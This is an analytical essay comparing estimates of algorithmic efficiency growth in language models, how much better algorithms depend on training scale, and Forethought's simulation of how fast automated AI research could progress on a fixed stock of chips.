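The usual starting point is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. It covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. A secondary summary, *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold gain in efficiency a year. Epoch's study concluded that better algorithms had contributed less to progress than larger training runs.

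Other estimates also put the rate at threefold to fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose 3.5-fold estimate covers later stages of training as well as pretraining.

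Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure with a different measure of performance. Most tests of AI become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to follow. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

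C = k ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, so that only compute varied. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, and the average k was 0.168.

Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families give factors of about five and four, while the third gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the best algorithms at each date, the central estimate rose to a factor of nine, with a range from 3 to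 40.

Ho raised his estimate further in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he warns that it might change from day to day. He is cautious partly because an earlier paper of his assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

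### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each estimate covers. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or teaches it to reason through problems. The omission matters more for recent models because reasoning models depend on post-training. Public data on post-training compute are still too limited to show a reliable trend, so even estimates that try to cover all of training capture post-training poorly.

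Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, with k at 0.168, it contributed about 0.25 units a year. The remainder implies that efficiency rose about 1.8-fold a year in the first period and 13-fold in the second. That could explain much of the difference between a threefold estimate for the years to 2023 and a tenfold estimate for recent years. But their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Reasoning models also owe some of their higher scores to using more inference compute, which a calculation based on training compute counts as better algorithms.

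The highest estimates are for catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing result falls. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several levels on an index of ten benchmarks, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with record-low training compute. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The paper's final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

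Catch-up can be fast. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model was more expensive to use because it wrote much longer answers, so greater use of inference compute offset some of the saving in training compute.

MIRI's method also picks up differences between companies. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. MIRI's post acknowledges that a week of research didn't produce that gain. A commenter argued that the results were due to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both used a lot of compute for their level of capability. When the author repeated the calculation without them, the weighted average fell to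 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

A developer that is catching up has help that the leader lacks. It knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader did it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues exclude models trained by distillation for this reason, though developers often don't disclose whether they used it. MIRI's author sees no reason to exclude them. That is sensible for a study of how quickly capabilities spread, but the relevant progress for a software intelligence explosion is at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to copy.

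Estimates of algorithmic progress can miss large amounts of compute when a model is distilled from a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with only 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Synthetic data poses the same problem when a large model has to generate it. Some apparent algorithmic progress therefore comes from compute used outside the final training run.

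Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. At a tenfold improvement each year, training would have become a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Ho doubts that changes in model design can account for that much, and thinks most of the gain comes from better data, along with a few innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improved only about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, likewise found in experiments that innovations accounted for only a small part of the estimated gains at small scale.

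Automation may also affect progress in data differently. Companies have bought much of their data from human specialists, and Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Automated researchers could design training tasks and generate synthetic data much faster than people, but they could not speed up the collection of new human work as much.

### Working out the share

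To compare algorithms with compute, let gA be the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year and gT the factor for training compute. Effective compute grows by gA × gT. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and the share due to algorithms is

ln(gA) / (ln(gA) + ln(gT))

The table uses 4.5 for gT, the middle of the four- to fivefold growth in training compute that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

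| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Stated range | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | | 24% |
| The 2024 Epoch AI study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 | 42% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | All of training | 3.5-fold | | 45% |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, without known distillation | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 54% |
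| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 | 59% |
| Ho's 2026 guess | All of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 60% |

The table omits the catch-up estimates because the growth of the largest training runs is the wrong comparison for them.

Algorithms' share of progress changes much less than their rate of improvement, because the share depends on logarithms. Increasing the rate from threefold to tenfold a year raises the share only from 42% to 60%. Still, the stated ranges are wide enough to leave the answer open. For Ho and colleagues' main estimate, the share could be anywhere from zero to 72%.

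The same paper allows a check that doesn't use the figure of 4.5. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year and b by about 0.30, so algorithms and data contributed 54% of the gain. The agreement with the earlier estimate is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence, because the 0.30 is what remains after the model accounts for training compute.

AI 2027's "about half" fits these estimates well. Kokotajlo and Lifland define software as algorithms and data together, so the fairest comparison is with the estimates for all of training, which run from 45% to 60%. Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, so if software accounted for exactly half of progress, efficiency would also grow 4.5-fold a year and effective compute about 20-fold. Davidson and Houlden estimate only tenfold growth in effective compute, which would imply 2.2-fold growth in efficiency, or a software share of 35%.

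An error in software's share of past progress would have little effect on the takeoff forecast. The forecast uses the share mainly in one of the two survey-based estimates of the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, where Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the interviewees' figures because only half of progress came from software. That method would give a multiplier of about 28 instead of 24 if the share were 42%, and about 20 if it were 60%.

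The rate of software progress matters more, because it determines how much progress a given speed-up produces. Davidson's threshold for a software intelligence explosion is a 100,000-fold gain within a year. That equals about ten and a half years of ordinary progress if software improves threefold a year, but only five years if it improves tenfold. If the speed-up were limited to sixfold, such an explosion would be impossible at the lower rate and just possible at the higher one, provided discoveries didn't get harder along the way. Faster past progress also raises estimates of r, unless research inputs grew faster as well.

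### Why the share doesn't settle the question

These calculations count only the compute used in final training runs, so they credit algorithms with the contribution of the compute that researchers used to find and test better methods. Some of the 54% of progress attributed to algorithms may therefore have depended on having more chips, not just on researchers' ideas.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of growth rates for staff at leading AI companies, the middle of which is about 2.5-fold a year, and growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. The calculation assumes that experiment compute grew as fast as the chip stock, that sigma is 1, and that steady progress requires steadily growing research effort. It then divides algorithmic progress between staff and experiment compute according to their growth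 rates and their weights in the production function. The next table adds the part due to experiment compute to the part due to training compute.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Weight on experiment compute: one third | One half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| 6-fold | 67% | 76% | 85% |
| 10-fold | 63% | 74% | 83% |

On these assumptions, growth in compute accounts for about 63% to 88% of all progress. Even if efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, with algorithms responsible for 60% of progress on the usual measure, most progress depends on growing compute. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives another reason to suspect that the usual measure understates the role of compute: some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run.

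Even if compute was responsible for most past progress, that doesn't show it would be a bottleneck. The calculation assumes a sigma of 1, at which a fixed stock of chips never sets a ceiling, and AI researchers could in principle make up for the missing growth in experiment compute if their numbers grew fast enough.

These possibilities are hard to distinguish using the historical record, because staff and experiment compute grew together. If both had tripled every year, research effort would also have tripled, whatever the value of sigma. The actual growth rates were similar. With equal weights, three years of 2.5-fold annual growth in staff and 3.3-fold annual growth in experiment compute would multiply research effort by 23.7 if sigma is 1 and by 22.8 if it is 0.7. No existing estimate of algorithmic progress is precise enough to detect a 4% gap. But the two values imply very different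 speed-ups if labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed.

The period around GPT-5 looks like a better test. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho attributes the improvement mainly to better data. If training compute doesn't grow at all, gT is 1 and the formula assigns all progress to algorithms. The improvement over that year is good evidence that models can keep getting better without larger training runs, and it counts against the strongest claims that progress depends on training compute. But OpenAI's total compute kept growing, so its researchers probably had more compute to work with over time, whereas in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware the supply would stay constant.

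## Whether better algorithms depend on scale to be found and to pay off

Some algorithmic changes help more as training runs grow. If most past gains came from such changes, a company that stopped enlarging its runs would progress more slowly. Researchers might also need large experiments to discover these changes. A method can help mainly at scale and still be easy to find in small experiments, so these are separate claims, though people often merge them. There is fairly good evidence that gains in pretraining depend on scale, but much weaker evidence that discovery does.

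### How a gain can grow with scale

Training a language model lowers its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Suppose an old and a new method follow these two scaling laws:

Old method: loss = C^(−0.06)

New method: loss = C^(−0.08)

C is training compute in units of 10^12 operations, and the loss includes only the part that more training can remove. The old method needs compute of C^(4/3) to match the new method at compute C, so the new method needs less compute by a factor of C^(1/3). That factor is 10 in a run of 10^15 operations, 100 at 10^18 and 10,000 at 10^24. Below 10^12 operations, the new method is worse than the old one.

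A scale-independent improvement doesn't change the scaling exponent. If it cut the old method's loss by 10% at every size, it would reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 5.8 in both small and large runs.

### What the ablations explain

Gundlach and colleagues started from Epoch AI's 2024 study, which by their reckoning implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. To find out which innovations produced that gain, they ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing its components with older versions one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

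| Component | Older version | Newer version | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser, which adjusts the model during training | SGD | AdamW | 1.87-fold |
| Placement of normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size | After each layer's main step | Before it | 1.87-fold |
| Encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44-fold |
| Activation function, applied inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
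| Normalisation formula | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Schedule for the size of adjustments | Several | Several | Less than 1.05-fold |

The savings also didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate results implies that replacing four components at once would raise the compute needed 3.43-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T. The size of the discrepancy depends on the method, since comparing individual training curves instead of fitted trends gives 2.7-fold.

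They also tested the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. It needed 6.28 times as much compute as the modern transformer. For innovations that are hard to test in small models, they took estimates from other papers: about twofold for mixture of experts, threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied together, these four factors give a gain of about 60-fold. The earlier estimate was more than 350 times as large. A 2026 revision of the paper changes some figures, such as raising the 6.28 to 7.9, but this hardly narrows the gap.

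### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers in eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 26 times as much to reach 4.4. Lower losses take larger runs, so the transformer's advantage was growing with scale. But the gap between the modern transformer and one with 2017-style components barely changed with scale, as did the gap between the two optimisers.

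By extending these trends, they estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 91-fold at the compute scale of 2017 and 725-fold at the 2023 frontier, which they put at 1.3 × 10^22 operations.

The other strongly scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised increasing data more slowly than model size as compute grew. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. The correction improved compute efficiency 3.7-fold at the scale of frontier models in 2023 and almost tenfold at the 2025 scale.

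Multiplying 725 by 3.7, and by 2.6 for all the scale-independent changes, gives roughly the paper's total of 6,930-fold, which is within about a factor of three of the earlier estimate. Measured in doublings, scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the total.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper as finding progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The first figure fits a gain of 60- to 100-fold over eleven years. The second is a little high, because a 6,930-fold gain over the same period is 2.23-fold a year. The 22,000-fold estimate would give 2.5-fold a year.

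The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the measured exponents would change the total greatly. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. Earlier studies disagree about whether design affects the exponent. One on speech found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, while one on translation found little difference between designs. Even so, scale-dependence would be unimportant only if the transformer's advantage stopped growing soon beyond the scales tested.

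### Progress at a fixed scale

Scale-dependence can make algorithms appear to improve even when nobody is discovering better ones. Suppose a company keeps using the modern transformer unchanged and enlarges its training runs 4.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year. The scaling laws above give almost the same figure, 61%, since the cube root of 4.2 is 1.61. If the company's hardware were fixed, it would stop enlarging its runs, and this apparent progress would stop too.

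Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the paper's first version to estimate the difference. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold in runs that grew with the frontier, doubling about every seven months. In runs of a constant 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every thirteen months, and most of that gain came from the transformer. One passage in Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives an even lower figure, 20-fold, for runs of that size.

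A slower underlying rate would lower r, the return to software research, and so make an intelligence explosion less likely. If progress without larger runs takes thirteen months per doubling instead of seven, r falls by almost half. Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 would then become roughly 0.3 to 1.1, most of it below the threshold of 1. But their range is for fixed hardware, so it may already include some of this reduction.

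Other evidence suggests faster progress at a fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs contributed nothing to that gain. Part of the gain may come from software that makes better use of the chips, which also reduces training time. Ablations that count operations don't capture this, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no ablations on data. The small gains they found since 2017 therefore probably understate what researchers can achieve without larger runs.

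How much scale matters after pretraining is less clear. An important recent technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Forethought thinks this probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

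### Josephson's two kinds of advance

Josephson applies the same idea to AI 2027. He and his colleagues at XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago, surveyed the literature and sorted advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only with a lot of compute.

They tested several innovations on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, roughly a tenth the size of the original. Three compute-independent ones (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute part of the transformer) together reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute. Josephson estimates from the literature that the transformer gives a 10-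 to 50-fold gain at large scale.

He suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, but doesn't show how he got the figure. If the transformer gave a 10- to 50-fold gain and the other three together gave a 3.5-fold gain, the transformer's share would be 65% to 76%, measured in doublings. That is close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 68% at the 2025 frontier.

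Josephson concludes that a software intelligence explosion is harder than it might seem, because the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". His experiments don't establish this. They used one model size, so the classification of each innovation rests partly on the literature. They also measured how much a finished method helps, which is weak evidence of how much compute its inventors needed to find it.

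Josephson's own examples suggest that discovery can require little compute. Multi-query attention's inventor tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was seldom a problem, and it became valuable as models grew. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson classes DeepSeek's most important innovations as compute-dependent, yet the company adopted them while export controls limited its access to the best chips.

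### How much compute past discoveries took

Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who wrote with Erdil) looked more directly at how much compute discovery takes in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper had used. The last column below converts his hardware figures to H100s, at about 10^15 operations per second each.

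| Innovation | Total operations | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into pieces | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | 50 |

The transformer is the clearest example of an improvement whose benefits appear at scale, but its inventors developed it on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at full speed could complete all the training runs in their paper in a total of about eleven hours.

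A quarter of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these produce exactly the same result more efficiently, so researchers don't need to train a model to check whether its quality suffers. They may still need many chips at once for a short time, as with ZeRO.

Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half used less compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. Researchers under such a limit would also save compute, for example by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

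Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, though, the total compute behind a typical one grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grew faster, at 4.2-fold a year. If both trends are right, the compute behind a typical innovation shrank by about 40% a year relative to the largest runs. That counts against the view that useful experiments must use a fixed fraction of the compute in frontier runs.

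Barnett's totals omit failed experiments that the papers don't report and most of the later work of checking that an innovation still helps in large models. He also studied only open models, so he may have missed discoveries that took more compute and that leading companies kept secret.

OpenBrain's compute for experiments shows how much these omissions matter. Barnett projects that the median innovation requiring significant compute would use about 10^24 operations in 2028. Dean's forecast gives OpenBrain about a million H100s for experiments in early 2027. At 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 40 minutes, enough for some 12,600 such projects a year. Even if only one project in a hundred succeeded, that would yield about 126 innovations. But a run of 10^27 operations, closer to the size of a frontier model, would occupy the same chips for a month. OpenBrain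 would therefore have enough compute to find many candidate innovations, but could test far fewer of them near frontier scale.

### Whether small runs can predict large ones

Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate. They can train two methods at several small sizes, measure how the gap between them changes and extend the trend. Under the scaling laws above, they would measure a 10-fold saving at 10^15 operations and a 100-fold saving at 10^18, and so predict a 10,000-fold saving at 10^24. If they mismeasured the second saving as 120-fold, they would predict about 17,000-fold instead. This large error wouldn't stop them from adopting the method.

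Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are a good example of this approach. They detected the transformer's growing advantage in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Forethought puts the advantage at about 28-fold already at 10^17 operations, which an H100 could perform in under two minutes at full speed. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew in hindsight which design to test. The transformer was also ahead at the smallest sizes they compared, so even a researcher who ignored the trend would have noticed its advantage.

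A method that starts out worse at small scale is much easier to miss. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist, and that limits on compute could therefore hinder the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use. A researcher with a small budget would have to keep testing such a method at several sizes to see that the gap was closing. Doing this for thousands of ideas would use up much of the compute that small experiments were supposed to save.

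Trends can also reverse. The advice from Kaplan and colleagues came from small runs and turned out to be wrong for large ones. The penalty for following it shrank between the sizes of their experiments and about 10^20 operations, so extending the trend would have suggested that the penalty was about to vanish, but beyond that point it grew. Later researchers traced the error to three causes: the models were small, the analysis left out the parameters that represent words, and the warm-up phase of training had the same length at every size. More careful researchers could have avoided the last two with the same chips.

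Small experiments can also mislead in the opposite direction. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering a model's training data helps when compute is scarce, but that not filtering at all is best when compute is abundant.

Even in a study of scale-dependence, Gundlach and colleagues may have misjudged the gain from mixture of experts. They treat it as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites two other papers that estimate larger gains that rise with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates are so far apart that extrapolation remains uncertain, even for a method that developers already use widely.

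Josephson accepts part of Davidson's reply. He thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s can reveal most compute-dependent advances without constant frontier-scale runs, and that companies with a lot of compute have an advantage because they can run many such experiments. This is a fairly mild constraint for AI 2027, since a million H100s could support 10,000 experiments of 100 chips each at once.

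### Automated researchers with small experiment budgets

Forethought suggests that extra compute can partly replace research taste. As runs grow, a scale-dependent method's advantage over existing ones also grows, which makes it harder to miss. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000, but its advantage would still be obvious.

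If hardware were fixed, AI researchers would have to substitute research taste for compute, recognising from weak signals in small runs what human researchers noticed only after more compute made it obvious. *AI 2027* assumes very large improvements in taste, but its survey did not test whether anyone can predict which methods will keep improving at scale.

James Tillman, who discusses this problem with Davidson on Forethought's podcast, is sceptical of one estimate of how far algorithms could improve. The estimate, based on Chinchilla scaling, implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If such estimates are too optimistic, progress on fixed hardware could reach its limit sooner, even if researchers need few experiments.

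However, scale-dependence does not always make an explosion less likely. Forethought describes pools of algorithms that become available as training runs grow. With fixed compute, no new pools would become available, but researchers might have barely explored the newest one. An explosion that began when training runs used 10^32 operations could also draw on algorithms that are useless at 10^27. Past progress at 10^18 operations is therefore a poor guide to how much AI researchers could find at the scale of OpenBrain's models. They might make rapid progress at first, then slow down as they ran out of algorithms that work at that scale, until the company carried out larger training runs.

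## Forethought's simulation of progress on fixed compute

With a fixed stock of chips, automated research could speed up or slow down over time. Which happens depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson argued that r might well be high enough for progress to accelerate. In August, Davidson and Houlden used r in a simulation to estimate how much progress an intelligence explosion would bring before it ended. The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with thirty equally capable AI systems, each thinking thirty times faster. Compute stays constant from then on. Davidson and Houlden consider this workforce closer to AI 2027's superhuman coder than to its superhuman AI researcher.

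### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, which they think has the best data. In that field, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Since efficiency doubled about every nine months, research effort must have doubled about every thirteen months.

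Estimates of r from other data differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an r of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. It calls the evidence inconclusive but says developers should still prepare for accelerating software progress. Tadepalli lists two estimates by Ho and Whitfill, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the estimate for language models has a range, 1.07 to 3.21, that lies wholly above 1.

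All the estimates come from periods when researchers' compute grew each year. Tadepalli gives Eth and Davidson's estimates as 1 to 4. Their best guess for fixed hardware is half that, 0.5 to 2. Davidson and Houlden adjust the computer vision figure in several steps.

| Adjustment | Reasoning | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better capabilities | A doubling of training efficiency also allows smarter models, which makes it worth about two doublings of the number of AI researchers | 2.8 |
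| Post-training | Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | Researchers can't keep running more experiments each year | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | Researchers lose the easy discoveries that each new scale used to offer | 1.7 |
| Diminishing returns up to 2030 | Software will be nearer its limits by the time AI automates research | 1.2 |

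Davidson and Houlden adjust for the scale of hardware using an OpenAI study of image recognition that held performance constant. The study found that efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every nine, so they multiply r by 9/16.

The final value of r is just above 1, and it depends on several judgments. For example, the factor of two for better capabilities is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would give a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would give about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6.

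### How the simulation works

The simulation uses Whitfill and Wu's equation for algorithmic progress with a sigma of 1, so compute never caps research speed. At the median values, compute and labour have equal weight, lambda is 0.6 and phi is 0.75. Research labour grows in proportion to software quality, because better software lets the same chips do more research.

Davidson and Houlden's r counts only the contribution of labour, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. (The threshold of 2 for equal weights, which Whitfill and Wu derived, applies to an r that also counts compute's contribution.) Each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of

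2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p is the number of times the pace of research would double if the number of researchers doubled overnight. It equals lambda multiplied by the weight on labour, which gives 0.3. After each doubling, r falls by the same amount, and it reaches zero when software hits its limits.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
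| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up uses much of the same evidence as the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, including the Forethought interviews and the polls about reduced compute. These give figures from 10 to 28, and the simulation's own equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier discoveries.

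### The median case by hand

Davidson and Houlden assume software has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that pretraining efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, shorten that to six to allow for post-training, and then halve that to three months because smarter models are worth more than extra copies. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days.

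They also assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so a year of overall progress is worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings. If the limits are 11 years of overall progress away, software can double 88 times before reaching them. With r at 1.2, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1), or −0.05, so the second doubling takes 3.4% less time than the first. Repeating this calculation gives the following path.

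| Doublings so far | Years of overall progress | r | Days for the next doubling | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.09 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.98 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 24 | 3 | 0.87 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.76 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.65 | 27 | 15.0 |

The first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress. Research never gets more than about a third faster than it was at the start, and it begins to slow after five months. Most of the gain comes from the initial speed-up, which the growing AI workforce sustains for a while as discoveries get harder.

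This is slower than AI 2027. Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute, or about six years of progress, would put AI researchers ahead of the best human by three times the gap between the best human and the median expert. The simulation's median case takes 26 months to get that far. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the superintelligent AI researcher, which is ahead by twice that gap, arrives eight months after the superhuman coder.

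The next table shows how the first year's progress changes when one assumption changes and the others stay at their medians.

| Change | Years of overall progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4 |
| Initial speed-up of 2 | 1.1 |
| Initial speed-up of 32 | 6.7 |
| Limits 6 years away | 3.4 |
| r of 0.8 at the start | 2.1 |
| No growth in research effort after the initial speed-up | 1.4 |

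### The probabilities

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, with values drawn at random from their ranges.

| Overall progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, which makes the main results about a 60% chance of three years of progress in one and about a 20% chance of ten years in one. Three years in one usually requires only a good initial speed-up and returns (r) that don't fall too quickly. Ten years in one also requires the limits on software to be distant and r to stay high until software is close to them.

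A variant that starts with today's AI and speeds up research gradually gives 59% and 32%. The second figure is higher mainly because this variant starts further from the limits and with a higher r.

### Correcting for growing experiment compute

Davidson and Houlden lower r from 4 to 3 to account for experiment compute, the adjustment most relevant to a compute bottleneck. They consider this reduction enough because post-training needs fewer large experiments and near-frontier experiments have not become more plentiful.

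Forethought's equation suggests a larger cut. If labour and compute have equal weight and have grown at the same rate, each has contributed half of the growth in research effort, so r should fall by half, from 4 to 2, when compute stops growing. The remaining adjustments then bring r down to about 0.8. In the median case, the first year would bring 2.1 years of progress instead of 4.4, and each doubling would take longer than the last from the start. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds on compute, r would fall even further.

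Davidson and Houlden could reply that their adjustment for the scale of hardware already covers part of this loss. Together, the two adjustments divide r by about 2.4, slightly more than the halving that the equation implies. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on how much the benefits of running more experiments overlap with those of running larger ones. The historical data can't separate these benefits, because the number and size of experiments grew together.

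Davidson and Houlden call their assumption of constant compute conservative, since a company would probably keep adding chips. More chips would speed up progress, but steady exponential growth in compute wouldn't turn a slowdown into an explosion. An explosion requires the growth rate of effective compute to keep rising. That rate is the growth rate of hardware plus that of software efficiency, so hardware growing at a constant rate only adds a constant amount to it.

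More chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. In the simulation's equation, steadily growing experiment compute eventually produces steady software progress if r is below 1 and the limits are far away. Steady past progress is therefore compatible with an r below 1 and with a slowdown once compute stops growing.

The assumption that sigma is 1 matters even more. The simulated workforce starts with 900 times the labour of the human staff, and seven doublings of software raise that to the equivalent of about 115,000 times. In the median case, this takes less than two and a half months. Davidson said that small differences in rho matter a great deal beyond about 100,000 times the human contribution, so nearly all of the simulated explosion happens in the range where a slightly negative rho could stop it.

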